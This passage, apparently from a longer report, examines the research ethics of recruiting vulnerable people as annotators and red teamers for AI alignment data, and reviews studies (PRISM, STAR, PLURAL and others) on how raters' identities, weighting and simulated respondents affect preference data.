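The CIOMS guidelines come closest to covering the whole problem. They require researchers to select groups for scientific reasons, not because a weak social or economic position makes them easy to recruit. Researchers must also justify excluding groups that need special protection, and give underrepresented groups appropriate access to research.

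CIOMS notes that refugees, the poor, the unemployed and some ethnic minorities are often called vulnerable. It tells ethics committees to examine the particular circumstances, if possible by consulting the people concerned, and to avoid excluding anyone because of a stereotype. For example, a committee can allow no more than minimal risk when participants get no personal benefit, or allow a study only if it concerns a condition that affects the group.

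The council favours broad recruitment partly because researchers may find it easier to impose unreasonable risks or undignified treatment when all their subjects are marginalised. Hawa would probably be safer in a pool that included people who could complain with little risk to themselves than in one made up entirely of refugees.

In 2024 the World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki, its statement of ethical principles for medical research, in the same direction. In the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards*, the physician Jack Resneck recalls "impassioned and consistent feedback" that excluding vulnerable people by default had left enormous gaps in medical knowledge. Under the revised declaration, researchers should weigh the harms of exclusion against the harms of inclusion. Research with particularly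 vulnerable people must respond to their health needs and priorities, and they must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should include them only if the research can't be done with a less vulnerable group, or if leaving them out would perpetuate or worsen the disparities they face.

PREPARED, a European research-ethics project, commented on the draft and persuaded the drafters to keep an older idea, that research can wrong people without harming them. PREPARED gives deceit as an example. A vendor that misled annotators about the purpose of their work might wrong them in this way even if the tasks were harmless.

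### Applying the same test to alignment data

These texts differ in detail, but a requester could draw a common test from them: whether the project needs this group in particular, whether the group stands to benefit, and whether the safeguards are adequate. The Common Rule is the weakest on benefit, since a board can approve a study that doesn't benefit its subjects if the knowledge is important enough to justify the risks.

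A lab passes the first question if it needs the views of rural Kenyan women, but not if it hires Kenyans only because their labour is cheap. In Hawa's case, the answer depends on the task. A lab doesn't need a refugee to test whether a chatbot will explain how to pick a lock, but it may need someone from her community to recognise a coded threat against that community.

Even then, the commission's preference for less burdened people is useful within a group as well as between groups. Members of Hawa's people who have settled abroad and found jobs may know the same slurs, and they can more easily say no. The lab could start with them and go to the camp only for things they are unlikely to know, such as current rumours there.

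Alignment data collection can fail the benefit test. Suppose the lab uses Hawa's prompts to improve an English-language product that hardly anyone in her community can use. Her community would bear the risks while others got the safer chatbot, much as ward patients once served as subjects for treatments that went mainly to private patients. CIOMS asks researchers in poor settings to involve the community from the start, including in discussing how to distribute any products and financial gain. Hawa's community might, for example, get free access to the improved model in its own language.

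These rules are only advisory for most annotation projects. The CIOMS guidelines cover health-related research and the Declaration of Helsinki covers medical research, so neither was written for chatbot raters. The Common Rule also covers behavioural research, but it applies to an annotation project only if the annotators count as human subjects.

### When a crowdworker is a human subject

*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) examines whether crowdworkers count as human subjects. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual *about* whom a researcher obtains information through interaction or intervention, and then uses, studies or analyses it. People also count if the researcher obtains or uses private information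 that identifies them, even without contact.

Some crowdworkers clearly qualify as research participants because the data collected is about them. In one experiment, researchers including Kaushik and Lipton paid one group of workers $0.15 for each question they wrote about a passage, and paid another group the same plus $0.15 for every question that fooled a model. The researchers then compared the two groups' questions to learn how each arrangement affected what workers did.

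When a worker labels words as nouns or verbs, the researcher interacts with the worker and uses the results, but the information that comes from the worker is about the words. Medical researchers rarely had to consider the difference between information from a person and information about them, because it is usually obvious who is on the research team and who is a patient.

Kaushik and colleagues first argue from symmetry that a task should count as the same kind of activity whether a researcher or a crowdworker does it. In their field, one team hired crowdworkers to highlight the passages that justified a label, while another team did its own highlighting. Symmetry alone shows only that the researcher and the crowdworker belong in the same category.

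They then give reasons for counting both as part of the research team. Researchers who label their own data do not seem to be experimenting on themselves. Their labels help build a study's tools and are not the evidence being analysed. And if supplying information were enough to make someone a human subject, every research team member would be one, which is absurd.

This argument is convincing for labeling nouns and verbs, but less so for collecting representative alignment data. If a lab recruits a rural Kenyan woman to learn what women like her think, a researcher in California can't do the task for her. The symmetry between researcher and annotator no longer holds, and the lab is treating her as part of a population sample, as a pollster would. The more a task depends on who the annotator is, the stronger the case for counting the annotator as a human subject.

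Review boards disagree about who counts as a human subject. Kaushik and colleagues quote Whittier College's guidance that questions about things, products or policies may not make the person answering a human subject. Loyola University's much broader guidance covers any project that publishes data from interviews, surveys or similar interactions. The same annotator could therefore be a research subject at one university and an assistant at another.

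### How few papers mention review, and how a project can avoid it

Shmueli and colleagues, cited by Kaushik and colleagues, found 703 papers that used crowdworkers at three leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 14 of them, or about 2%, mentioned ethics review or an exemption from it. This count doesn't show how many projects broke the rules, since some needed no review and others may have had it without reporting it. But Kaushik and colleagues point out that researchers can't declare their own human-subject studies exempt, because a board has to certify the exemption. If many of the papers that didn't mention review involved human subjects, some researchers probably skipped a required step.

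Researchers can also divide a project so that neither half needs review, even though a single team doing both halves would need it. For example, one team pays people to write questions, trains a model on them and releases the dataset with an anonymous number for each worker. Because the team has analysed only the questions and not the workers, it may not need review. A second team then downloads the dataset and studies how the workers differ. It may not need review either, because it has never dealt with the workers and can't identify them.

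Kaushik and colleagues describe question-answering datasets released with anonymous worker numbers. Geva and colleagues later used these datasets to train models that predicted which worker had written a given text. The two groups of researchers did not necessarily divide the work this way on purpose. Anonymity protects workers against some misuses of the data, but nobody has checked how the original researchers treated them while collecting it.

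Kaushik and colleagues propose adding one word to the definition of a human subject, so that it applies when a researcher uses, studies, analyses or *releases* the information. The first team would then need approval if its dataset could answer questions about the workers. A team that kept its data private could still file two protocols, one to collect the information and another to analyse an anonymised copy, so they also suggest that boards review related studies together as a portfolio. That would be awkward in machine learning, where researchers often think of their questions after seeing the data.

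### Three annotation tasks

Suppose a university team with a federal grant pays people to rank chatbot answers according to written guidelines. On Kaushik and colleagues' reading, the annotators are assistants and the project needs no ethics approval, because a graduate student could do the same job and the data is about the answers. If the team instead tells annotators to use their own opinions, as researchers did for the Community Alignment dataset, their status is less clear. Their preferences are partly information about themselves, but Whittier's exception for questions about products might still apply.

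If the team also surveys the annotators' age, religion and income, and compares how different groups rank the same answers, it is doing research about the annotators, so they are human subjects. But this research will often be exempt. For example, the Common Rule exempts surveys if the researcher does not record who the respondents are, or if disclosing their answers would not put them at risk of legal trouble or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation.

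An exempt study generally does not have to meet the rule's requirements on equitable selection, extra safeguards for poor people or detailed consent. A board may certify the exemption after a brief review, without asking why the team recruited in a slum. Comparing groups makes the annotators human subjects, but that status may do little to protect those who would find it hard to refuse. If the team only collects the survey answers and releases them for others to analyse, it may not even need an exemption.

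Red teaming about one's own identity may or may not count as human subjects research. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke unsafe replies from a chatbot, then used the conversations to train safer ones. Kaushik and colleagues think these workers may not have been human subjects, because the information was not about them in the relevant sense. But Xu and colleagues also sorted offensive language into types, so other researchers could have used the data to infer which workers were most inclined to use each type, or best at it.

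If Hawa did this work for the university and the team studied only the chatbot's failures, a board might class her as an assistant and not review the work. If the team also recorded her ethnicity and analysed which replies distressed her, it would be studying her. The usual exemptions would then fit poorly, partly because writing attacks is more than answering a survey. The exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" requires the activity to be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researcher must have no reason to expect subjects to find it offensive. Red teaming a chatbot for hatred of her own people could hardly meet these conditions.

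She would then be entitled to a proper review, with additional safeguards if the board judged her vulnerable. Her working day would be almost the same in both versions, but the team's plans for the data would determine whether anyone had to consider how the work affected her.

### When a company does the work privately

The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and to institutions that have agreed to follow it. A lab that pays for its own research and has made no such commitment doesn't need a review board's approval under the rule, even if its annotators would clearly count as human subjects at a university. If such a lab randomly assigned refugees to different pay rates and recorded how much abuse each group tolerated before quitting, the rule would not require it to justify choosing refugees, tell them the purpose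 or let them stop without a penalty.

Whether the Common Rule applies depends more on who funds the work than on where the annotators are. A US university that recruits annotators in Nairobi under a federal grant has to follow the rule, or procedures that the funding agency accepts as equivalent, but a private lab without federal funding doesn't have to, even if it recruits in Ohio. Much of a company's alignment work might not count as research anyway, because it aims to improve a product rather than produce generalizable knowledge.

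Partnerships between companies and universities can go without ethics review. If a company collects judgements from annotators and later gives a university an anonymised file, the academics may not need approval, because they have had no contact with the annotators and can't identify them. Adding "releases" to the definition would not help, because the company was never subject to the rule.

Kaushik and colleagues do not want review boards to treat every crowdworker as a human subject. They would leave annotators who are really doing a job to employment and workplace safety law. One clear advantage for someone like Hawa is that a labour inspector would be more likely to object to pay of $2 an hour than to $20, which a review board may see as undue influence.

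## Experiments on whether a rater's identity changes the data

Recruiting Hawa for her judgements makes sense only if she would judge chatbot replies differently from, say, a student in Ohio. Researchers have found differences between groups, but most are modest, and they depend a lot on what the raters are judging.

### Earlier evidence

Identity seems to matter most when the content is about the rater's own group. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues in which LGBTQ identity affected how people rated the toxicity of homophobic content. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, reports that annotators were significantly more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. It also cites an experiment with simulated juries of annotators, in which changing who sat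 on the jury altered 14% of the verdicts on whether a comment was toxic.

The DICES dataset (2023) made it easier to compare groups. In the version that Orlikowski and colleagues use, 104 people rated the safety of 350 conversations with a chatbot, and nearly all of them rated nearly every conversation. The other four datasets they use average only four to nine ratings per text. If a group makes up a tenth of the raters, a text with seven ratings has about an even chance of getting none from that group. If it gets only one, an unusual rating could reflect the group or just that person.

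### Who rates the models, and which model wins

Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset by having 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to chatbots and rate the answers. In the United States and the United Kingdom, they recruited samples of at least 300 people that roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 country studies with quotas so that countries with many Prolific workers would not crowd out their neighbours. They paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £10.50 per person.

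Participants consented on much better terms than the annotators who worked on "Pillbox Bratwurst". They could read who was running the study, that the models might produce harmful text, and that the researchers would publish their answers under an ID number. They could decline any demographic question, stop whenever they liked, and withdraw their data within 14 days. But anyone who left partway through a stage lost the pay for that stage, so stopping was costly for someone who needed the money. The task also required a laptop or desktop computer. Hawa has only a smartphone, as do about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies, according to Munir and colleagues.

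Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to have six conversations, two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. Unlike OpenAI's annotators in 2022, participants had no guidelines on what made an answer good.

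Women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. The researchers tested many links between demographic group and topic, and 11% were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Even when people asked the same question, such as whether God exists, their preferences differed.

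The sample also affected how the models ranked. Compared with their ranks among all participants, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Seven places is a big move in a ranking of 21 models, but some of the regional differences may be due to chance, because the top ten models were hard to tell apart in random samples of 100 participants.

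The regional groups are also narrower than their names suggest. Of the participants in the Middle East group, 94% were from Israel, and everyone in the North America group outside the United States was Canadian. Because participants chose their own topics, it is hard to separate their values from what they happened to ask about.

Kirk and colleagues used a simulation to test more directly whether leaving people out makes them worse off. They drew random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched participants in each country, let each sample pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited everybody. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a worse model. They then drew samples of 100 from men only, white people only, and people aged 45 or over.

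When only men chose, the US population as a whole did worse than when 100 people from the full sample chose. This holds in a strong sense that economists call first-order stochastic dominance. For any level of satisfaction *t*,

P(satisfaction > t, full sample chooses) ≥ P(satisfaction > t, men choose)

so the men were never more likely to reach a given level, however high or low one sets it.

Models chosen by 100 white Americans suited the population at large slightly better than models chosen by a representative panel of 100, but they suited non-white people worse. A lab that measured only average satisfaction would have counted the all-white panel as an improvement.

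Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three random other models. A perfectly representative panel that picks one model for everyone will therefore still leave most people preferring a different one. The simulation covers only the choice between finished models, so it cannot show how much a new model would change if a lab trained it on a different group's ratings.

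### Judging abuse and provoking it

Most PRISM conversations were not about the rater's own group, but *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) assigned content about a group to annotators who belonged to that group, a method called demographic matching. In this Google DeepMind study, 225 red teamers attacked a proprietary chatbot and 286 people annotated the results. Many people did both jobs, so 313 took part altogether.

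A program assembled each red teamer's instructions from a template. The instructions specified a rule for the chatbot to break, how aggressive to be, and what kind of user to imitate. For the rules against hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, they also specified a group to target, such as Black women. Members of the target group carried out half of the attacks on it, and outsiders carried out the rest.

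Two annotators then rated whether the chatbot had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third annotator read both explanations and gave another rating. The annotators normally belonged to the target group, but the researchers sent some conversations to outsiders to compare their ratings with those of group members. The p-value in the table is the chance of a gap at least this large if group membership made no difference.

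| | Group members | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators judged the hate speech rule broken | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Annotators judged the stereotypes rule broken | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attackers got the chatbot to break the targeted rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attackers got the chatbot to break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Group members flagged hate speech noticeably more often. For stereotypes, the gap was small enough to be chance.

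Weidinger and colleagues report inconsistent combined figures for the two rules. Group members found a rule broken in 45% of cases, but the figure for outsiders is 30% in the text, 39% in the table beside it and 38% in an appendix. Outsiders' separate rates for the two rules are both 41%, and a combined rate should fall between the separate rates, so 30% is almost certainly an error and even 39% looks a little low. The real gap between group members and outsiders is probably 4 to 7 percentage points, not 15.

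Group members and outsiders tended to object to different things. Group members objected more often when the chatbot referred to their group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's bigoted remark, and they were more willing to excuse a reply because it came with a disclaimer. A lab would therefore not get the same judgements from outsiders just by telling them to be stricter.

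Group members had no clear advantage in getting the chatbot to misbehave. This is a surprise, because the researchers had expected them to know the insults and stereotypes aimed at their own group better than outsiders would. It is also good news for consent, because a lab may need group members to judge content about their group but not to provoke abuse of themselves. In Hawa's case, somebody else could write the attacks and she could rate the replies. She would still have to read hateful material, which can be distressing, but she would not have to invent it. Red teaming took up about half of the project's 3,236 hours, so giving all of it to outsiders would spare the targeted groups a good deal of work.

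This may not apply to Hawa, though. All the participants lived in the United States, and the attacks targeted broad racial and gender groups whose stereotypes most Americans know, whereas hardly anyone in Ohio knows which words people use to threaten Hawa's minority. The researchers also counted how often attacks succeeded, so group members could have found different or more realistic faults without scoring any higher. And a non-significant result does not prove that the two sets of attackers were equally good, especially as group members were six points ahead on breaking any rule at all.

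Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind also fell short of their recruitment targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, even though they paid by the hour at or above the local living wage. Judging by the published percentages, the 313 participants included about six non-binary people, four Muslims and three people aged 65 or over. Many Asian men in the United States have good jobs and can easily turn down annotation work. Some groups may be scarce because their members have better options, and a lab that wants to recruit them has to make the work more attractive.

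### Why a group difference says little about one person

The nine-point gap on hate speech would add up over thousands of conversations, but it barely helps predict what one annotator will decide. Members of the targeted group find the rule broken 50% of the time, and outsiders 41%. If half the annotators are members, someone who always guessed "not broken" would be right 54.5% of the time. Knowing who belongs to the group would not improve that score, because "not broken" is still the better guess for outsiders and either guess is right half the time for members. Group membership accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ratings.

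Orlikowski and colleagues tested how well demographics predict individual ratings. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated short texts or conversations for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict the rating each person would give. One version was given only the text. Other versions were also given the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number unique to that person, or both.

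In one test, the model predicted ratings by people whose other ratings it had trained on. Demographics improved its predictions a little, and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no real difference. In another test, the model predicted ratings by people who weren't in its training data, and demographics hardly helped. If the model had learned how older women tend to rate rudeness, for example, it should have applied that to an older woman whose ratings it hadn't trained on.

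So why did demographics help with familiar people? The researchers compared people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data with people who shared a common combination. The improvement was largest for those with unique combinations, and there was no consistent gain for the others. The model was mostly using demographics as a name tag. (This is also a privacy problem. Members of small groups are the easiest people to pick out of a dataset that has no names in it.)

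These results do not contradict the ones from Google DeepMind. Identity seems to matter most when a text is about the rater's own group, and most of these texts were not chosen for that reason. The data also covered only four characteristics. The evidence on prediction is mixed too. Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse.

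Still, the weak predictions are another reason not to treat one Hispanic rater's answers as the Hispanic view. They are also a reason for labs to be cautious about using simulated respondents in place of missing groups.

### Recruiting for experience, or asking about it

Demographic categories might predict poorly because they are a bad stand-in for people's experiences. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) therefore compared recruiting people who have relevant experience against prompting people to think about the experience they have.

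The researchers hired 104 annotators in the United States and Canada to rate short synthetic posts about immigration, religion or gender from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). Half had passed a screen for relevant experience, such as having migrated or belonging to a minority religion, and the other half for lacking it. Most readers would see the posts as ordinary opinion, but someone in the targeted group might read them quite differently.

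Before rating any posts, 60 of the annotators did a reflection exercise. They read about a local dispute, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants, and then talked with a language model about their own connection to the subject. The model turned the conversation into a short first-person account, which they could reread as they worked. The other 44 rated the posts without doing the exercise.

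Screening made no detectable difference to the harm ratings (p = .61), although screened annotators felt the posts had more to do with their own identity. Reflection raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 (p = .029), and the share of ratings at "clearly harmful" rose from 9.5% to 17.3%. Annotators who had reflected agreed with each other less. On posts about gender, the average hardly changed, but the ratings spread out because some people had become more concerned and others less.

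Munir and colleagues conclude that a person's background affects their ratings when something brings it to mind, and otherwise may not. That's plausible, but the evidence against screening is weaker than it appears from p = .61. With 52 people in each group, the study would often miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation. Screening also failed for five of the 12 people recruited for having no relevant experience of religion. They reported direct personal experience, which would make any real difference look smaller.

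The reflection result is also open to doubt. The researchers chose posts on which background was especially likely to matter, so they regard their effects as an upper bound. People who have just spent several minutes discussing prejudice may guess that they are expected to find more of it. The researchers reply that such a hint should have pushed everyone towards the same answer, but agreement fell. This is a fair point, though agreement could also have fallen because some people took the hint and others ignored it.

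Even if the effect is real, reflection can't replace recruiting members of the group. When annotators without the relevant background rated posts about gender, they often drew on their social class or where they grew up. This may have made their answers more thoughtful, but a straight man reflecting on his working-class childhood can't show a lab how a trans woman would read the post. The experiment also had no independent standard for deciding which ratings were better.

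Reflection made the typical session about eight minutes longer, which costs only $1.90 to $2.50 at the study's rates of 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour. The personal burden on participants may be more significant than the expense. Several disclosed discrimination, religious hostility or an insecure immigration status, and Munir and colleagues advise anyone who uses the method widely to treat this emotional labour as a burden on workers.

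Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *Label from Somewhere*, a qualitative study with no comparison group. They asked 30 crowdworkers to judge whether short texts were fair and to note which parts of their identity had influenced each judgement. Participants slowed down and became more open about the limits of their own perspective, but the exercise also exposed them emotionally. People who agree to rate texts for money may not have agreed to discuss experiences such as being deported.

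### How many people a small group has to supply

If one person cannot stand in for a group, a lab needs to recruit several, and for small groups the numbers become awkward quickly. Suppose a lab wants to know what share of a group would call a certain reply offensive. With a random sample of *n* people and a true share of *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A group that makes up 1% of the population would have 15 people in a proportional sample of 1,500, the size of PRISM. If about half of them found a reply offensive, the margin of error would be 25 percentage points, so a lab could conclude only that the share in the whole group is probably between a quarter and three quarters.

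To reduce the margin to 5 points, the lab needs about 385 people from the group, which is 26 times the group's proportional share. Without oversampling (deliberately recruiting more of a group than its share), the lab would need a total sample of about 38,500.

Oversampling is much cheaper. At £10.50 per person, the 370 extra people would cost about £3,900 in pay, while a proportional sample of 38,500 would cost about £404,000. Doubling the pay of all 385 members of the group would add only about £4,000. Decent pay is unlikely to stop a lab from including a small group in a survey of this size. It is harder to find 385 members who are reachable and willing.

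A lab might try to get by with the 15 people it has and ask each of them to rate more replies. This helps less than one would expect, because ratings by the same person tend to resemble each other. If *m* is the number of ratings per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between ratings by the same person, the ratings are worth only as much as this many independent ones:

effective sample = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

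If 15 people rate 50 replies each and ρ is 0.2, their 750 ratings carry about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the margin of error is still 12 points. The effective sample can never exceed 15 / 0.2, or 75, however long they work. Getting more hours from a few willing members wears them out, and the lab learns little more about everyone else in the group.

The figure of 385 also assumes that the lab picks people at random, and nobody recruits refugees that way. If all 385 come from one camp, speak English and own a phone, the lab will have a precise estimate of what English-speaking phone owners in that camp think. Their relatives who have settled abroad might disagree, and so might older people in the same camp.

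Oversampling also changes who bears the burden. Each member of the small group becomes 26 times as likely to be recruited as under proportional sampling. If the lab can reach only the poorer members, it will concentrate its requests on them, which is close to what the Belmont Report warned about.

This burden is hard to justify if the lab only wants an overall average. The lab has to weight the oversampled group's answers back down to 1% so that they don't distort that average. If the group differs from everyone else by nine points, including it then moves the average by less than a tenth of a point. Recruiting 385 people makes sense if the lab will use their answers separately, for example to decide which remarks about their group a chatbot should avoid.

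### Judgements that get lost

Researchers sometimes recruit members of small groups and then discard their answers. In their review, Munir and colleagues cite a finding that 42% of experiments excluded minorities during data cleaning by dropping categories with too few people. Other researchers take a majority vote on each item, which has much the same effect when a group is nearly always outnumbered.

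Many teams do this because they treat agreement as the main sign of quality. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They argue that annotators can agree and all be wrong. They also list identity as a separate source of problems, because a sensible label may be useless if it comes from someone outside the population the team wanted to hear from.

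A lab can fairly easily ask the same annotator the same question again later, which would help it tell a minority judgement from a careless one. If Hawa flags a remark about livestock as a call to violence, and flags it again a month later, she probably didn't click the wrong button. But researchers rarely do this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 language technology papers reported this kind of consistency.

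Annotators may also keep their real judgements to themselves. According to Munir and colleagues, the threat of non-payment pushes workers in poorer countries to suppress their own cultural views and guess what the requester wants. A lab that pays Kenyan annotators for their own judgements could then receive their guesses about what Californians think. The people with the least power to refuse the work also risk the most by giving an unwelcome answer, so their weak position can undermine both their consent and the data. A lab that wants honest disagreement could pay for time worked, as Weidinger and colleagues did, and promise not to reject anyone's work for differing from the majority.

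## Attempts to represent missing groups without recruiting them

If a lab could learn a group's judgements without asking anything more of its members, it would not need to recruit Hawa, and nobody would have to worry about whether she could refuse. Labs can try to do this by giving extra weight to answers from the few members they already have, reusing answers that people once gave to a survey, or having a language model answer as if it belonged to the group.

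### Counting the same people more

Pollsters correct a lopsided sample by giving each person a weight

w = P / S

where *P* is the share of the population that belongs to the person's group and *S* is the group's share of the sample. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tried this on labels for offensive tweets. In their simulation, half of the population was quick to take offence, but such people supplied only a third of the labels. Their weight is therefore 0.5 / 0.333, or 1.5, and everyone else's is 0.5 / 0.667, or 0.75. Since the first is twice the second, a lab gets the same result by copying each of the underrepresented group's labels once.

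Models trained on the lopsided labels gave worse estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive, and copying labels fixed this almost completely. Yes-or-no accuracy was about the same whichever labels the models learned from, so a lab that measured only accuracy would not have noticed the problem. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the correction helped only on tweets the annotators disagreed about.

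Eckman and colleagues tested weighting in an easy case, because their simulated annotators differed only by type. The annotators of each type who were present were therefore a fair sample of those who were missing. In a real group, the few members who work on an annotation platform may be younger and better educated than the rest, and giving their answers more weight amplifies that difference too.

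Weighting also makes the results noisier, because a few people's quirks count for more. A standard approximation for how many equally weighted people a weighted sample is worth is

effective number = (Σw)² / Σw²

The table applies it to a pool of 100 raters and a group that makes up 20% of the population.

| Group members in the pool | Weight of each | Effective number of raters | Variance of the overall average, relative to a proportional pool |
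|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 68 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 38 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 4.6 |

Weighting loses little precision when a group is present at half its population share, but the loss grows steeply as the share falls further. Anthropic's main 2022 pool had one Hispanic rater among 28. Hispanic people are about a fifth of the US population, so that rater would get a weight of about 5.6, and the weighted pool would be only about as precise as 16 equally weighted raters. One person's taste would determine a fifth of the result. That rater agreed to give an opinion and probably never expected to represent tens of millions of people.

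Even when weighting corrects the overall average, it gives the lab no new information about the group. If the pool has no members of the group, weighting is impossible because the formula would divide by zero.

### Turning old surveys into training data

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) is based on the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries interviewed between 2017 and 2022. Its samples are nationally representative, unlike the annotation pools of 2022. But nobody can train a chatbot directly on an answer such as "leisure time: rather important", so the researchers converted the answers in four steps.

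1. They sorted the survey's 59 groups of questions and kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing. They dropped the ones about facts and personal habits.
2. They chose 100 respondents in each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education.
3. For each respondent and question group, they gave a language model the person's demographic profile, the questions and the answers. The model invented five situations in which such a person might ask a chatbot for advice, each with one reply the person would prefer and one they would reject.
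4. They had a model expand these short replies into the kind of answer a chatbot would normally give.

This makes 20,500 comparisons per country and 410,000 in all, though Agarwal and colleagues put the total at roughly 500,000. In one example, a factory worker whose workplace has had two accidents in a month asks whether to join an unofficial strike for better safety. The preferred reply advises against joining, although no interviewer asked the respondent about this situation.

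The synthetic comparisons might reflect a national stereotype instead of the respondent's own answers. To check for this, the researchers took 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe and used a simple statistical model to guess each person's country. It was right 89.4% of the time from the original answers and 78.0% from the synthetic comparisons, against 20% by chance. The synthetic comparisons also preserved the spread of values within each country, with a mismatch of about 5%. The researchers read 50 comparisons and judged 49 of them faithful to the respondent's answers. They also found some oddities, including a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

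The country test is less reassuring than it looks, because the models that wrote the comparisons were told where each respondent lived. Agarwal and colleagues tried to cancel this out by analysing the difference between preferred and rejected replies. Their India experiment is a better check, because it repeated the procedure with made-up personas instead of survey respondents. They trained a small Llama model on about 5,000 comparisons of each kind. The personas brought the model 7.0% closer to India's scores in a separate study of national cultures, while the survey respondents brought it 18.1% closer. Real people's answers evidently added something the language models could not supply themselves.

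With the full data, the error fell by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also compared replies from the trained and original models, and chose the trained model's as more typical of their country about 66% of the time. In Brazil the preference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers used the prompts on which the two models differed most. The evaluators were also a narrow group. Of the 68 Indians in the study, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. Prolific had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe for either country to take part, so no Zimbabweans checked the model trained on Zimbabwean values.

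Training removed much of the variety. Models trained for different countries differed only about 18% as much as the countries themselves do, and a different training method raised this to 30%.

Small groups are harder to represent. A minority that makes up 1% of a country would supply about one of its 100 respondents, and a household survey might miss a refugee camp altogether. The questions are also very general. Interviewers asked people how important family and work were to them and whom they would not want as neighbours, but not whether a remark about livestock was a call to violence.

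### What the survey respondents agreed to

Outside Europe, the interviews were part of the World Values Survey, whose master questionnaire includes instructions on consent. Interviewers had to explain that they were working for a non-commercial academic research programme, that taking part was voluntary and anonymous, and that researchers would use the answers "in a generalized format only". In most countries people consented orally, and they could withdraw at any stage.

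The instructions do not mention training chatbots, and ChatGPT appeared only as this round of interviews was ending. A respondent might still be content with PLURAL, since interviewers promised, following a script, that the answers would help people understand what the world believes, and university researchers have used them to make models less Western. But "generalized" suggests averages, and PLURAL works through respondents one at a time and offers their individual profiles to other researchers. Social scientists analyse individual records all the time, though, so the phrase may mean only that nobody will publish a person's answers under their name. In their ethics statement, Agarwal and colleagues defend keeping views that many people would find objectionable, such as that bribery is justifiable, but they do not discuss the respondents' consent.

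Commercial use would be harder to defend. The World Values Survey lets people download its data only for non-profit purposes and forbids them to redistribute the files. A company that trained a product on the original answers would break those conditions. Agarwal and colleagues have publicly released synthetic conversations that a model wrote from the answers, and it is unclear whether the conditions also cover these.

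The promise of anonymity has also weakened. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, point out that putting a respondent's record into a model's prompt is a new use of personal data. In a sample from an American survey panel, four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of respondents, eight survey answers singled out 18%, and all twelve together singled out 90%. To identify someone, an outsider would still need to know their answers, though a relative or an employer might know several.

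These respondents were much freer than Hawa. They gave one interview, read nothing hateful, and risked no income by saying no. The weakness in their consent is its scope, which future surveys could fix by asking about AI training. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares models with people who answered a questionnaire in 2020, and reports that those people explicitly consented to academic reuse of "de-identified aggregated data". That wording plainly allows a university to reuse the answers in aggregate, but not a company to train on them.

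### Asking a model to answer for the group

Simulation requires no answers from the group. A researcher tells a model to answer a question from the perspective of, say, a Black woman living in America. Early results were encouraging. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backstories of real participants in an American election study and got sets of answers that correlated with the human ones at 0.90 to 0.94.

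Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, looked for errors that a good overall match can hide. They collected open-ended answers from 3,200 people in the United States, including members of 16 identity groups speaking for themselves and outsiders imitating them. They asked four models from 2023 the same questions and collected 100 answers for each identity. They used six measures of similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of the members or the imitators.

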